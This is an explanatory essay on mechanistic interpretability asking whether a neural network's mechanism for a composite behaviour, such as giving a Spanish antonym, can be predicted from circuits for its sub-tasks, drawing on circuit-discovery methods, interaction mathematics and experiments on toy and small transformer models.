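# Can the mechanism of a composite behaviour in a neural network be predicted from the mechanisms of its parts?

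## What counts as a part, a composite and a prediction

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that aims to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers have explained, at least in outline, how language models perform many small tasks, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, or giving a plausible end year for a war. They have mostly studied these tasks one at a time, but models in ordinary use constantly combine them, and nobody can study every combination. It would therefore be useful to know how much researchers can infer about a combination from the mechanisms of its parts, before studying the combination itself.

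In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) give a model ten worked examples and then the word "bogus". The correct answer is its Spanish antonym. If f finds the antonym and g translates it into Spanish, the task is g(f(x)), which takes "bogus" to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Suppose a researcher already understands how this model finds antonyms and how it translates into Spanish. The question is what she can predict about how it produces the Spanish antonym.

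A composite behaviour is any behaviour that people can describe as two or more simpler ones chained, combined or chosen between. The description does not determine the mechanism. A model asked for the Spanish opposite of "bogus" might first translate it to "falso" and then find the opposite in Spanish, or it might go straight to "auténtico" with no middle step. The output is the same either way. Even an exact description does not settle which mechanism the network uses. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) studies operations on strings of symbols, where "repeat" gives the same result as copying the string twice, but a network need not run its copying mechanism twice to produce that result.

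### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are almost all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token position it carries a long list of numbers, a vector, from the first layer to the last. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave out a rescaling step and write the result as a sum:

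h = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + …

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, A is what a layer's attention heads add, and M is what its MLP adds.

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. One head might bring "bogus" to the position where the answer must appear, and another might bring the information that the earlier answers were in Spanish. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much larger set of numbers, the neurons, passes them through a nonlinear function and writes the result back to the stream. Researchers often look in the MLPs for stored associations, such as the one between "bogus" and "authentic".

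A transformer is harder to take apart than a simple sum would be. It adds up the outputs of its heads and MLPs, but each output depends on the total of everything before it, so switching off an early head may change the outputs of later components. The joint effect of two components can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects, and this difference is their interaction.

Single neurons often make poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "Spanish". Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of its concept, and that changing the activity should change the related behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and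 colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers also use "feature" to mean the thing in the world that the direction stands for, such as a curve in an image. Of the two, an experimenter can switch off only the direction.

Any of these is called a component once someone gives it a role in an explanation. Components can be large or small. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) examine in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single true way to divide a network, just as a biologist may study organs, cells or molecules, and that a decomposition should be judged by the understanding, prediction and control it supports. This seems right, but it makes failures hard to interpret. When the parts do not predict the whole, the whole may be more than its parts,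 or the researcher may have picked the wrong parts.

### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of components, with their connections, that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when the experimenter switches off the rest. The crudest way to look for one is ablation, which means switching a component off, usually by replacing its output with zero or its average value, and checking whether the model does worse. If removing a head ruins the Spanish antonym, ablation does not show whether the head deals with opposites, deals with Spanish, or is necessary for the model to write anything sensible at all.

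Activation patching does better. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lays out the steps. An experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as prompts asking for the Spanish antonyms of "bogus" (auténtico) and "ancient" (moderno). She runs the model on the "ancient" prompt and saves its internal activity. Then she runs it on the "bogus" prompt, but overwrites the output of one component with the saved output. If this makes "moderno" more likely relative to "auténtico", that component carries information about which word the prompt asks about. If she instead saved the activity from a prompt asking for the French antonym of "bogus", the same experiment would pick out components that deal with the language. A patching result always concerns the difference between the two prompts, and it doesn't support claims about prompts unlike them.

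To build a circuit, researchers typically start at the output, find the components that feed it most strongly, and work backwards. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned this procedure into an algorithm. The search is slow because even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, has 32,491 connections to test. Most recent work therefore estimates the effect of each patch from gradients, which is less accurate but scores every connection in a few passes.

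Testing components one at a time can also mislead. If a late component needs input from both A and B, copying A's output from a successful run into a failed one restores nothing, because B's output is still wrong. If the late component needs input from only one of them, corrupting A's output in a successful run does no harm, because B's output is enough. A looks useless in both cases. Corrupting A would reveal its role in the first case and restoring it would do so in the second, so it is worth running both experiments. The second arrangement occurs in real models, where researchers call the spare components backup heads. It makes reasoning from parts to wholes harder, because a circuit identified using antonym prompts may omit a spare component that starts to matter only when the model also has to translate.

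After finding a circuit, researchers usually check its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit, run on its own, reproduces the full model's output on the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) normalises this with the formula (m − b′) / (b − b′). In an invented example, the measure is the model's score for "auténtico" minus its score for "moderno", and the full model reaches b = 4 on the "bogus" prompt and b′ = −2 on the "ancient" prompt. The experimenter then runs the "bogus" prompt with only the circuit intact, while every connection outside it carries activity from the "ancient" run, and gets m = 3.4. Faithfulness is then 5.4 / 6, or 0.9. A score of 1 would mean that the circuit matches the full model's result on the "bogus" prompt, and 0 that it only matches the result on the "ancient" prompt.

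Overlap is the share of components that two circuits have in common. Say the antonym circuit has 20 components, the translation circuit has 25, and 15 belong to both. Together they contain 30 different components, so the overlap is 15 / 30 = 0.5. Mondorf and colleagues also report the shared part as a fraction of the smaller circuit, which here would be 15 / 20 = 0.75, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. Suppose the circuit for the Spanish antonym has 34 components, of which 28 come from the two known circuits. The other six are bridge components, which belong to the composite's circuit but to none of the circuits for its sub-tasks, so nobody could have listed them from the catalogue.

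A circuit that overlaps heavily with a working one may still fail, because the two can differ in the one head that carries the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore insist on measuring faithfulness separately. Two different circuits can also both be faithful to the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness, so a composite might reuse one and not the other. Li and Subramani add that a circuit should be consistent, with mostly the same components recurring across examples, and specific, differing from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Specificity matters for prediction because, if the same components turned up for every task, predicting that the Spanish antonym will use them would be correct but uninformative.

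### Vectors as parts

Some researchers work with another kind of part, vectors that they can add to a model. The names for these vectors are confusing. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses "task vector" to mean a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Weights are the numbers fixed by training. Adding the task vector, scaled up or down, to the original model's weights changes that model permanently.

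Function vectors and steering vectors are made from a model's activations, the numbers it computes anew for each input, and are added back to them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds a function vector from prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving antonyms. It averages the outputs of a few influential attention heads over those prompts and adds the averages together. Inserting the vector into an unrelated run makes the model carry out the task. A steering vector strengthens or weakens a trait. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), the usual method is to subtract the activations on one kind of prompt from those on its opposite ("Love" and "Hate", or "Truthful" and "Deceptive") and add the result while the model generates text.

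Many papers also call the activation kind "task vectors". *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) describes both uses and adopts the one in activations. The two need to be distinguished because success at adding weight differences is not evidence that activation vectors can be added, or vice versa. Neither kind is a mechanism in the way a circuit is. Todd and colleagues state explicitly that a function vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the network carries out, so a researcher can have a working antonym vector without knowing how the model finds antonyms.

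### Four kinds of composite

The word "composite" covers cases that ask quite different things of a network.

1. A chain applies one function to the result of another, as in the Spanish antonym. The output of the antonym step has to arrive in a form, and at a layer, that the translation step can use.

2. A blend shows two traits at once, for example an answer that is both formal and sceptical. No trait waits for the other. The risk is that they pull on the same internal directions and one drowns the other out.

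3. A choice selects between skills: translate the word if it is a noun, give its antonym if it is an adjective. Complete knowledge of both skills leaves out whatever does the selecting.

4. A long run of actions is what an AI agent produces when it reads files, runs commands and acts on what comes back. Each action changes the input to the next one, and chains, blends and choices can all occur along the way.

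Circuit methods suit some of these cases better than others. Barez and colleagues note that most of these methods explain how a model produces a single token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to analyse. So for a long run of actions, there are few known parts from which to predict the whole.

### Three things to predict, and when

A prediction about a composite can be about one of three things. The first is which components the model will use. For example, one could predict that the model will produce the Spanish antonym using the antonym circuit, the translation circuit and little else. One can score this prediction by measuring overlap and counting the bridge components.

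A prediction can be about how well the composite will work. If a model finds the right antonym for 90% of words and translates 80% of the results correctly, a naive forecast for the chain is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Models can fall short of such forecasts. One form of shortfall is the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets every step right separately. If a model gets both steps right separately for 70 words out of 100 but gives the correct Spanish antonym for only 42 of those 70, the gap is 28 / 70, or 40%.

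A forecast can also say what the model will do with a given input. The model might answer "auténtico", stop halfway at "authentic", or translate without reversing and answer "falso". For safety this is usually the forecast people want, and it does not follow from the other two. A researcher may know which heads will be active and still not know which wrong answer to expect. Barez and colleagues suggest a fair test: ask people to predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs, with and without the mechanistic explanation, and measure how much the explanation improves their predictions. The comparison is needed because people who have watched a model for an afternoon can make decent guesses without knowing its mechanism.

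An advance prediction is a statement about the composite made from the parts alone, before anyone examines the composite's own mechanism or performance. In an explanation after the fact, researchers first find the composite's circuit and then notice that its pieces resemble known ones. This is useful to know, but it is a much weaker test, because with hundreds of heads to choose from, researchers can nearly always find some resemblance. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish exploratory experiments, which look for a circuit, from confirmatory ones, which check a circuit already proposed. Even a confirmatory experiment normally checks a circuit against the task it came from. To count as advance prediction, a study of the Spanish antonym would have to specify the antonym and translation circuits first, write down what they imply for the combination, and only then run it. Many studies of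 composition offer only the later explanation, so they provide weaker evidence that composites can be predicted than their titles may suggest.

Researchers hope to predict composites from their parts so that they can join known circuits "without having to rediscover every possible combination from scratch", as *CircuitTree* (2026) puts it. Even 100 skills make 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered triples, far more than anyone will study by hand. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the opposite possibility, in which a model handles every task in a different way. Having a circuit for each task would then be no more useful to researchers than having the full model. An auditor with a complete catalogue of the parts would still have to test each combination separately, and would learn nothing about untested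 ones. If models reuse their parts in some combinations but not others, the catalogue helps predict untested behaviour only if the auditor can tell beforehand which combinations reuse them.

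## What mathematics says about predicting a whole from its parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system complex when it has many parts whose interactions make the properties of the whole hard to work out, even for someone who knows every part and the laws that connect them. He thought predicting the whole was manageable when the parts interact only weakly.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within a room nearly agree while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building has one temperature. Over the first few hours, an observer can predict what happens in a room from that room alone. Over days the other rooms matter,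 but only through their average temperatures. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each part depends on the others only in aggregate.

According to Simon, nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems but common in nature. He attributed this to complex systems evolving much faster when they can form from smaller, stable pieces. This explanation gives little reason to expect a transformer to be nearly decomposable. Training adjusts all the weights together, and all the components share one residual stream, so there are no obvious boundaries between subsystems. Simon met a milder version of this problem in economics, where most prices depend strongly on only a few others but consumption is tied to almost every industry. He had to loosen his definition to allow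 for it.

Weak links can also have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about Simon's work, notes that in a non-linear system a small initial difference can grow into a large difference in outcome, which makes it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's.

### Measuring an interaction

To say how weak is weak enough, one needs a number. Take any measurement f of a model's behaviour, such as its score for the right answer, and two parts, A and B, that an experimenter can switch on separately. Their interaction is

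I = f(both) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither)

Suppose the model scores 1 with neither part, 3 with A alone and 4 with B alone. A adds 2 and B adds 3, so the additive forecast for both is 6. The interaction is defined as the actual score minus this forecast, so it is 2 if the model scores 8 and −1.5 if it scores 4.5. By this definition, the forecast plus the interaction equals the actual score whatever that score is. The forecast is useful only if there is reason to believe, before measuring the combination, that the interaction is small.

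The interaction between two parts depends on the scale used to measure f. If A raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.2, B does the same, and together they raise it to 0.4, the interaction is 0.1. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because each part doubles the probability. The interaction can also depend on the input, as Zhu, Li and Cai found for pairs of task vectors in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026).

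For small changes to a model's weights, calculus gives an estimate of the interaction. Let θ be the original weights, u and v two changes to them (two task vectors, say), and L the model's loss on some task, which is a measure of its error. Near θ, a smooth loss is approximately a constant plus a slope term and a curvature term:

L(θ + w) ≈ L(θ) + g·w + ½ wᵀHw

Here g lists the slope of the loss along each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. Now make both changes, so that w = u + v. The slope term splits cleanly into g·u + g·v. The curvature term splits into ½ uᵀHu + ½ vᵀHv + uᵀHv. Every piece except the last already appears in the separate effects of u and v, so subtracting those effects leaves

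I ≈ uᵀHv

Suppose a toy model has two weights, x and y, that start at zero, and its loss is 3x + 2y + 4xy. Raising x by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the loss, raising y by 0.1 adds 0.2, and doing both adds 0.54. The extra 0.04 is the interaction, which is 0.1 × 4 × 0.1. If both changes are half as large, their separate effects halve but the interaction falls to a quarter, so the sum of the separate effects predicts the combined effect more reliably when the changes are small. The two changes are orthogonal because they affect different weights, but they still interact, since the slope of the loss along x depends on y.

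Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give an exact version for smooth losses. The interaction is the average of uᵀHv over the weight settings that include some fraction of u and some fraction of v. If the curvature never exceeds K there, the size of the interaction is at most K‖u‖‖v‖, where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The interaction can have either sign, as *DisTaC* (2025) notes for a similar expansion, so it may make the merged model better or worse than the additive forecast.

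Combining three or more changes can introduce further terms that are not present in any pair. *HyperFix* (2026), which presents a method for correcting merged models, proves that these higher-order effects shrink faster than low-order ones as the task vectors get smaller, provided the loss is smooth. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes, and Ji and colleagues warn that a set of changes can fail together even if every pair in it is compatible.

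A combination can work badly even when the interaction is zero. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the score on task A is x − 2y and the score on task B is y − 2x. One specialist model raises x by 0.1 and gains 0.1 on task A. Another raises y by 0.1 and gains 0.1 on task B. A model with both changes scores −0.1 on both tasks, worse than the original model's score of zero. The interaction is zero, and the damage comes from each specialist's effect on the other's task. Someone who had tested both specialists on both tasks would have predicted the result exactly, but someone who had tested each specialist only on its own task would have expected an improvement.

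### Task vectors that leave each other alone

A model can satisfy a stronger condition, under which task vectors do not disturb each other at all. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call it weight disentanglement. Suppose that fine-tuning an image model on photographs of cars gives the task vector τ₁, and fine-tuning it on handwritten digits gives τ₂. The model is disentangled for these tasks if, with both vectors added, it treats photographs of cars exactly as it would with τ₁ alone, digits exactly as it would with τ₂ alone, and all other images as the original model would. For an input x from task i,

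f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ + αᵢτᵢ)

where α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the two vectors.

A network can meet this condition without being linear. The effect of τ₁ on car photographs can be arbitrarily complicated, so long as τ₂ has no effect on them. The condition is also separate from accuracy, since two useless task vectors could satisfy it perfectly. To measure how far a model departs from it, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count how often adding the second vector changes the model's predictions on the first vector's inputs, and vice versa. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, few predictions changed when both strengths were small, but many did when both rose above 1. The cross term in the expansion likewise grows with the product of the two strengths.

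Pretraining seems to produce this property. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with one of the networks starting from random weights, fine-tuning on single tasks reached an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding the task vectors gave only 5.5%, about what the untrained network scored. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because a network that starts from random weights probably has to move them further, and larger changes interact more. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds that disentanglement can also come from how researchers construct the task vectors.

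The definition of weight disentanglement requires that the tasks' inputs not overlap, which is a serious limitation for composite behaviours. An image shows a car or a digit, so only one task vector is relevant to it, but a request for the Spanish antonym of "bogus" requires two skills on the same input. Weight disentanglement would let a model give antonyms on one prompt and translate on the next without either skill interfering with the other, but it does not imply that the model can feed the result of one skill into the other.

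### Effects that appear only in combination

The cross-term estimate relies on the loss being smooth, but networks often contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. For example, a unit might output max(0, a + b − 1), which adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Either a = 0.8 or b = 0.8 alone gives 0, but together they give 0.6. The interaction is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6, which is the whole effect.

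A researcher who raises each input from zero while keeping the other at zero will see no change in the output. The output is flat around the starting point, so its first and second derivatives there are zero, and the formula uᵀHv also gives an interaction of zero. If this unit triggers a harmful behaviour, each input will pass its own safety test. Testing pairs can also miss an interaction. A unit that outputs max(0, a + b + c − 2) gives 0 when any one or two inputs are 0.8 and the rest are zero, but 0.4 when all three are 0.8.

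The researcher would have found the two-input effect by removing inputs instead, since taking away either one drops the output from 0.6 to 0. Activation patching has the same blind spots when researchers run it in only one direction, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, give a general account of what circuit searches miss as a result. They sort the connections into a component into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. In idealised form, with each input either present or absent, the gates behave like this:

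| Gate | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Corrupt A in a working run | Restore A in a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Output drops | No change |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | No change | Output recovers |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Output drops by half | Output recovers by half |

Ablation therefore misses OR gates, and restoration misses AND gates. How much is missed also depends on the search method. A search that removes connections one at a time deletes the first branch of an OR gate it tests, because that branch is dispensable, then keeps the second, which has become essential. The search order determines which branch is kept. A method that scores every connection at once from gradients misses both branches.

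Most circuit searches use only ablation. The circuits they find can still be faithful, because one branch of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the model's output. This is one way a model can have several circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues combined both directions of testing and got circuits that were more complete and varied less between runs, but scored about the same on faithfulness. A good faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a circuit includes its backups.

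Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in a real model, GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. They assigned a connection to an AND gate if only ablation found it, to an OR gate if only restoration found it, and to an ADDER gate if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two in AND gates, little damage in OR gates, and much less damage than removing two in ADDER gates. AND gates typically joined components with different roles, while OR gates almost always joined components with the same role, as one would expect of backups.

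These labels are less exact than the gates on a computer chip because they depend on how many connections each search keeps. If one search keeps many more than the other, the comparison mislabels ADDER connections as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues avoid this by making both searches keep similar numbers of connections, but this assumes the right cut-off more than it finds it.

Even so, knowing the gates could be more useful for predicting composites than a plain list of components. Suppose one task uses a certain connection and another task works only if that connection is off. The two tasks are compatible if the connection is one branch of an OR gate in the first task, because that task can work without it, but they conflict if it belongs to an AND gate. Chen and colleagues propose using gates to check whether tasks can be combined, but they have not yet tried it.

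### The number of combinations

Researchers could test combinations of components directly instead of relying on single-part tests, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A set of 100 components contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ subsets of any size. One of the models that Li and Subramani examined has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, which form 705,078 pairs and about 279 million triples. The 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs. Each test also needs a range of prompts, because interactions can change with the input.

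Simon used a combination lock to show what makes a search like this feasible. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries settings blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can work on one dial at a time and needs only about 500. Additive components are like dials that click, because a researcher can detect the effect of each without getting the others right. If she tests the inputs to an AND gate one at a time from a failed run, she sees no such effect. She can detect each input's effect if she starts from a working run, but there may not be one for a composite that the model has never carried out.

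### When the parts do not determine the whole

Even unlimited testing of the parts would not always be enough to predict the whole. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) constructed a case where the parts do not determine the whole. They used anchor functions, a family of artificial tasks that *Anchor function* (2024) had proposed as an equivalent of laboratory mice for language model research.

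Each input contains a number, called the key, followed by two of four symbols, called anchors. Anchor 1 means "add 5", anchor 2 "add 1", anchor 3 "subtract 2" and anchor 4 "subtract 8". Of the 16 possible pairs, 14 mean applying both functions in order, so a key of 50 followed by anchors 1 and 2 gives 56. Applying the functions for the pair (3, 4) in order would subtract 10, but the researchers trained the model to subtract 6, so that 50 becomes 44 instead of 40. They left the pair (4, 3) out of training.

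Someone who knows exactly what anchors 3 and 4 do in every other pair will predict 40 for the pair (3, 4) and be wrong. Their knowledge of each anchor is correct, but the exception is a property of the pair. They could find it by studying the network's response to that pair, but that would not be predicting it in advance.

The untrained pair (4, 3) has two plausible answers. If a model has learned what each anchor does, it will subtract 10. If it has learned that the order of the anchors never matters, which is true of all the training examples, it will copy the exception and subtract 6. Zhang and colleagues found that the outcome depends largely on the size of the random weights at the start of training. Models with small initial weights tend to compose the two functions, while models with larger ones tend to copy the exception. If the initial weights are larger still, deep models in particular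 memorise individual examples and do badly even on pairs they were trained on.

The models that compose also work differently inside from those that copy. In a two-layer model that composes, the first layer brings the key to each anchor separately, and the second layer combines the results. In a model that copies the exception, the first layer merges the two anchors into a representation of the pair, and the second layer then brings in the key. Zhang and colleagues say this second model learns ten mappings, one for each unordered pair, instead of four functions. It therefore has no component that subtracts 2, even though the description of the task includes one.

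These results show what is possible more than what is typical, because the researchers tried nine learning rates for each setting and reported the best accuracy for each answer. Later studies found other influences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, held out both orders of one pair, with no exception in the training data. They found that small initial weights and strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, helped the model learn each anchor's own rule. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, found that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, has a strong bias towards composing.

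How well a transformer learns to compose can depend heavily on when weight decay is applied. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) used a version of the task in which each anchor reshuffles 16 symbols at random, and tested small transformers on pairs of anchors they had not seen together. Applying weight decay only during one well-placed quarter of training gave 93% accuracy, slightly more than applying it throughout. Applying it only during the first quarter gave 15%, but starting that window 100 steps later, in a run of 20,000 steps, raised the average to 61%. Ali also found that very small initial weights made composing less reliable, contrary to the earlier advice. The timing effect did not appear in modular arithmetic or in SCAN, a standard test of combining commands, so we can't assume this schedule will work everywhere.

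All these models are tiny, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often large language models behave in the same way. But they show that two networks can have the same architecture, train on the same examples and answer every familiar pair correctly, yet give different answers to a new pair. There is therefore no general guarantee that a network's answer to a new pair can be predicted from these facts. Predicting it would require knowing whether the network represents the anchors separately, which tests on familiar pairs do not reveal.

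### Multiplying success rates

The naive forecast of a chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates, which falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the forecast is about 90% for two steps and about 36% (0.95²⁰) for 20.

Simon used the same calculation in a parable about two watchmakers. Their watches have 1,000 parts, and each time they add a part there is a 1% chance that the phone will ring and the unfinished assembly will fall apart. One watchmaker has to complete the whole watch without interruption, and succeeds in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of attempts, or about 44 in a million. The other builds stable units of ten parts, finishes 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of them at the first attempt, and loses only a few parts at each interruption. Simon estimated that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Both face the same chance of interruption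 at each step, so a forecast for a chain also needs to account for whether a failure ruins everything or only the latest piece.

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the success rate of the whole chain if the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, a chain of 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time can have any overall rate from 0 to 95%. The overall rate is 95% if every step fails on the same 5% of inputs, and 0 if each step fails on a different 5%. The exact overall rate is the first step's success rate times the second step's rate among cases where the first succeeded, and so on along the chain. These conditional rates cannot be calculated from the separate ones, so finding them requires running at least part of the chain.

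Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps could give an estimate that is wrong in either direction. The estimate is too low if some inputs are hard at every step, or if the model corrects its mistakes. It is too high if the model's own intermediate results are harder to work with than the clean inputs in the separate tests. It also leaves out the possibility that a model may fail to recognise that it should combine the steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 language models worked examples of two simple tasks and of the two combined. Adding more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combination, and they often carried out only one of the two steps.

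### What has to be measured

Ji and colleagues prove that merging two weight changes, u and v, gives a lower loss than the original model on every task if their separate effects on the loss add up to an improvement of at least μ on each task and K‖u‖‖v‖ is smaller than μ. The separate effects are easy to measure, but K is hard to measure because it is a limit on the curvature everywhere between the original weights and the merged ones. Ji and colleagues have not established K for the language models they tested. Their guarantee also concerns a smooth loss, which can improve while the number of correct answers falls.

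Near-decomposability is also useful only if someone has shown that the interactions in a particular network are weak, and multiplying success rates requires evidence that the steps fail independently. None of the theorems in this section implies that training produces networks with these properties, or that a network that has them for one combination will have them for another.

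## Experiments in models whose sub-tasks are known by construction

Theory does not settle whether trained networks have parts that combine predictably, so researchers have to test it. The cleanest tests use artificial tasks, because the experimenters choose the sub-tasks and write the rule that combines them. A network may still split the task differently than the experimenters did, but this is easier to notice in an artificial task.

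### Looking for sub-tasks inside a composite

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks on a composite task and then looked for its sub-tasks inside them. In one version, an image model received four pictures, each showing two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. Three followed a two-part rule, that one shape is inside the other and that the two are in contact, and the fourth broke it.

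A network could check the two halves separately or learn a single template for the whole arrangement. To find out which, the researchers searched the trained network for a subnetwork, a small set of its weights, that could compute "inside" but not "in contact". If the network checks the halves separately, this subnetwork should do better on pictures that break the "inside" half than on pictures that break the other. Deleting it should leave the full network worse on the first kind of picture than on the second. If the network uses one template, accuracy should fall equally on both kinds. The deletion test matters more, because a search through millions of weights might find a subnetwork that works alone but that the full network never uses as a unit.

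Lepori and colleagues repeated this with other pairs of visual properties, with three image architectures, and with rules of grammatical agreement in a small language model. Many of the networks had separable subnetworks for the sub-tasks, but most did not separate them perfectly. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language models.

In these experiments, the researchers started with a network that already performed the composite behaviour and used examples of each sub-task to guide their search for the parts. The results make it more plausible that networks have parts worth cataloguing, but they don't test whether someone could use such a catalogue to predict the mechanism of a new composite.

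### Joining two circuits

Mondorf and colleagues started from the parts. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on about 83,000 examples of ten operations on strings of symbols, including combinations of operations. Six of the operations take a single string, and the prompt always names the operation:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
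| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them or delete one. For each operation, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit of neuron activations that stayed faithful when all other activations were replaced with average values. The circuits kept between 13% of the activations, for copy, and 39%, for the hardest way of joining two strings. The search method also recovered every relevant neuron in small networks compiled from known programs, so it seems sound at least where the right answer is known.

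They then ran each circuit on prompts for the other operations. The circuit for repeat copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the circuit for copy never repeated one correctly, even though repeating a string is the same as copying it twice. This makes sense because the researchers found the copy circuit using copy prompts, which never require the model to go back to the start of the string after reaching the end. The search could therefore discard any component that does so.

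The repeat circuit contains only 42% of the copy circuit, although the meanings of the two operations might suggest that it would contain all of it. It still copies strings well, while the reverse circuit contains 57% of the copy circuit and never copies a string correctly. So even in a model built around ten closely related operations, the proportion of components that circuits shared was a poor predictor of what a circuit could do.

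The most striking results came from joining circuits by union, which means keeping every component that belongs to either one. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Components kept | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat circuit | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| Reverse circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap circuit | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| Repeat with reverse | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
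| Swap with reverse | 57 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 33 |
| Swap with repeat | 89 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 84 | 31 |

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits reaches 78% accuracy on the echo task, although the repeat circuit alone reaches only 6% and the reverse circuit alone 0%. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reaches 33% on the shift task but loses much of its accuracy on the swap and reverse tasks.

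It seems unlikely that anyone would have predicted this from the meanings of the operations. An explanation for echo can be made up afterwards, but it fits A B C D D C B A as well as it fits the actual output, A B C D D. In this explanation, the repeat circuit writes out the string and continues past its end, while the reverse circuit begins with the last symbol. The explanation also doesn't show why the union almost loses the ability to reverse a string.

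The result for shift is even harder to explain this way. Joining swap with repeat does almost as well on shift as joining swap with reverse, so the improvement probably has little to do with reversing. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding a second circuit moves the first one's activity towards a pattern that suits some other task the full model can perform. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't predict which task will benefit.

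Size may also explain the improvement, since a larger piece of the model may behave more like the full model, which echoes strings almost perfectly when prompted to. Going by the reported sizes and overlap, the union of repeat and reverse keeps about 28% of the activations, whereas the echo circuit keeps only 15%. Adding as many randomly chosen neurons to the repeat circuit as the union adds would show how much of the improvement comes from size. Size can't explain everything, though, because the unions also lose skills.

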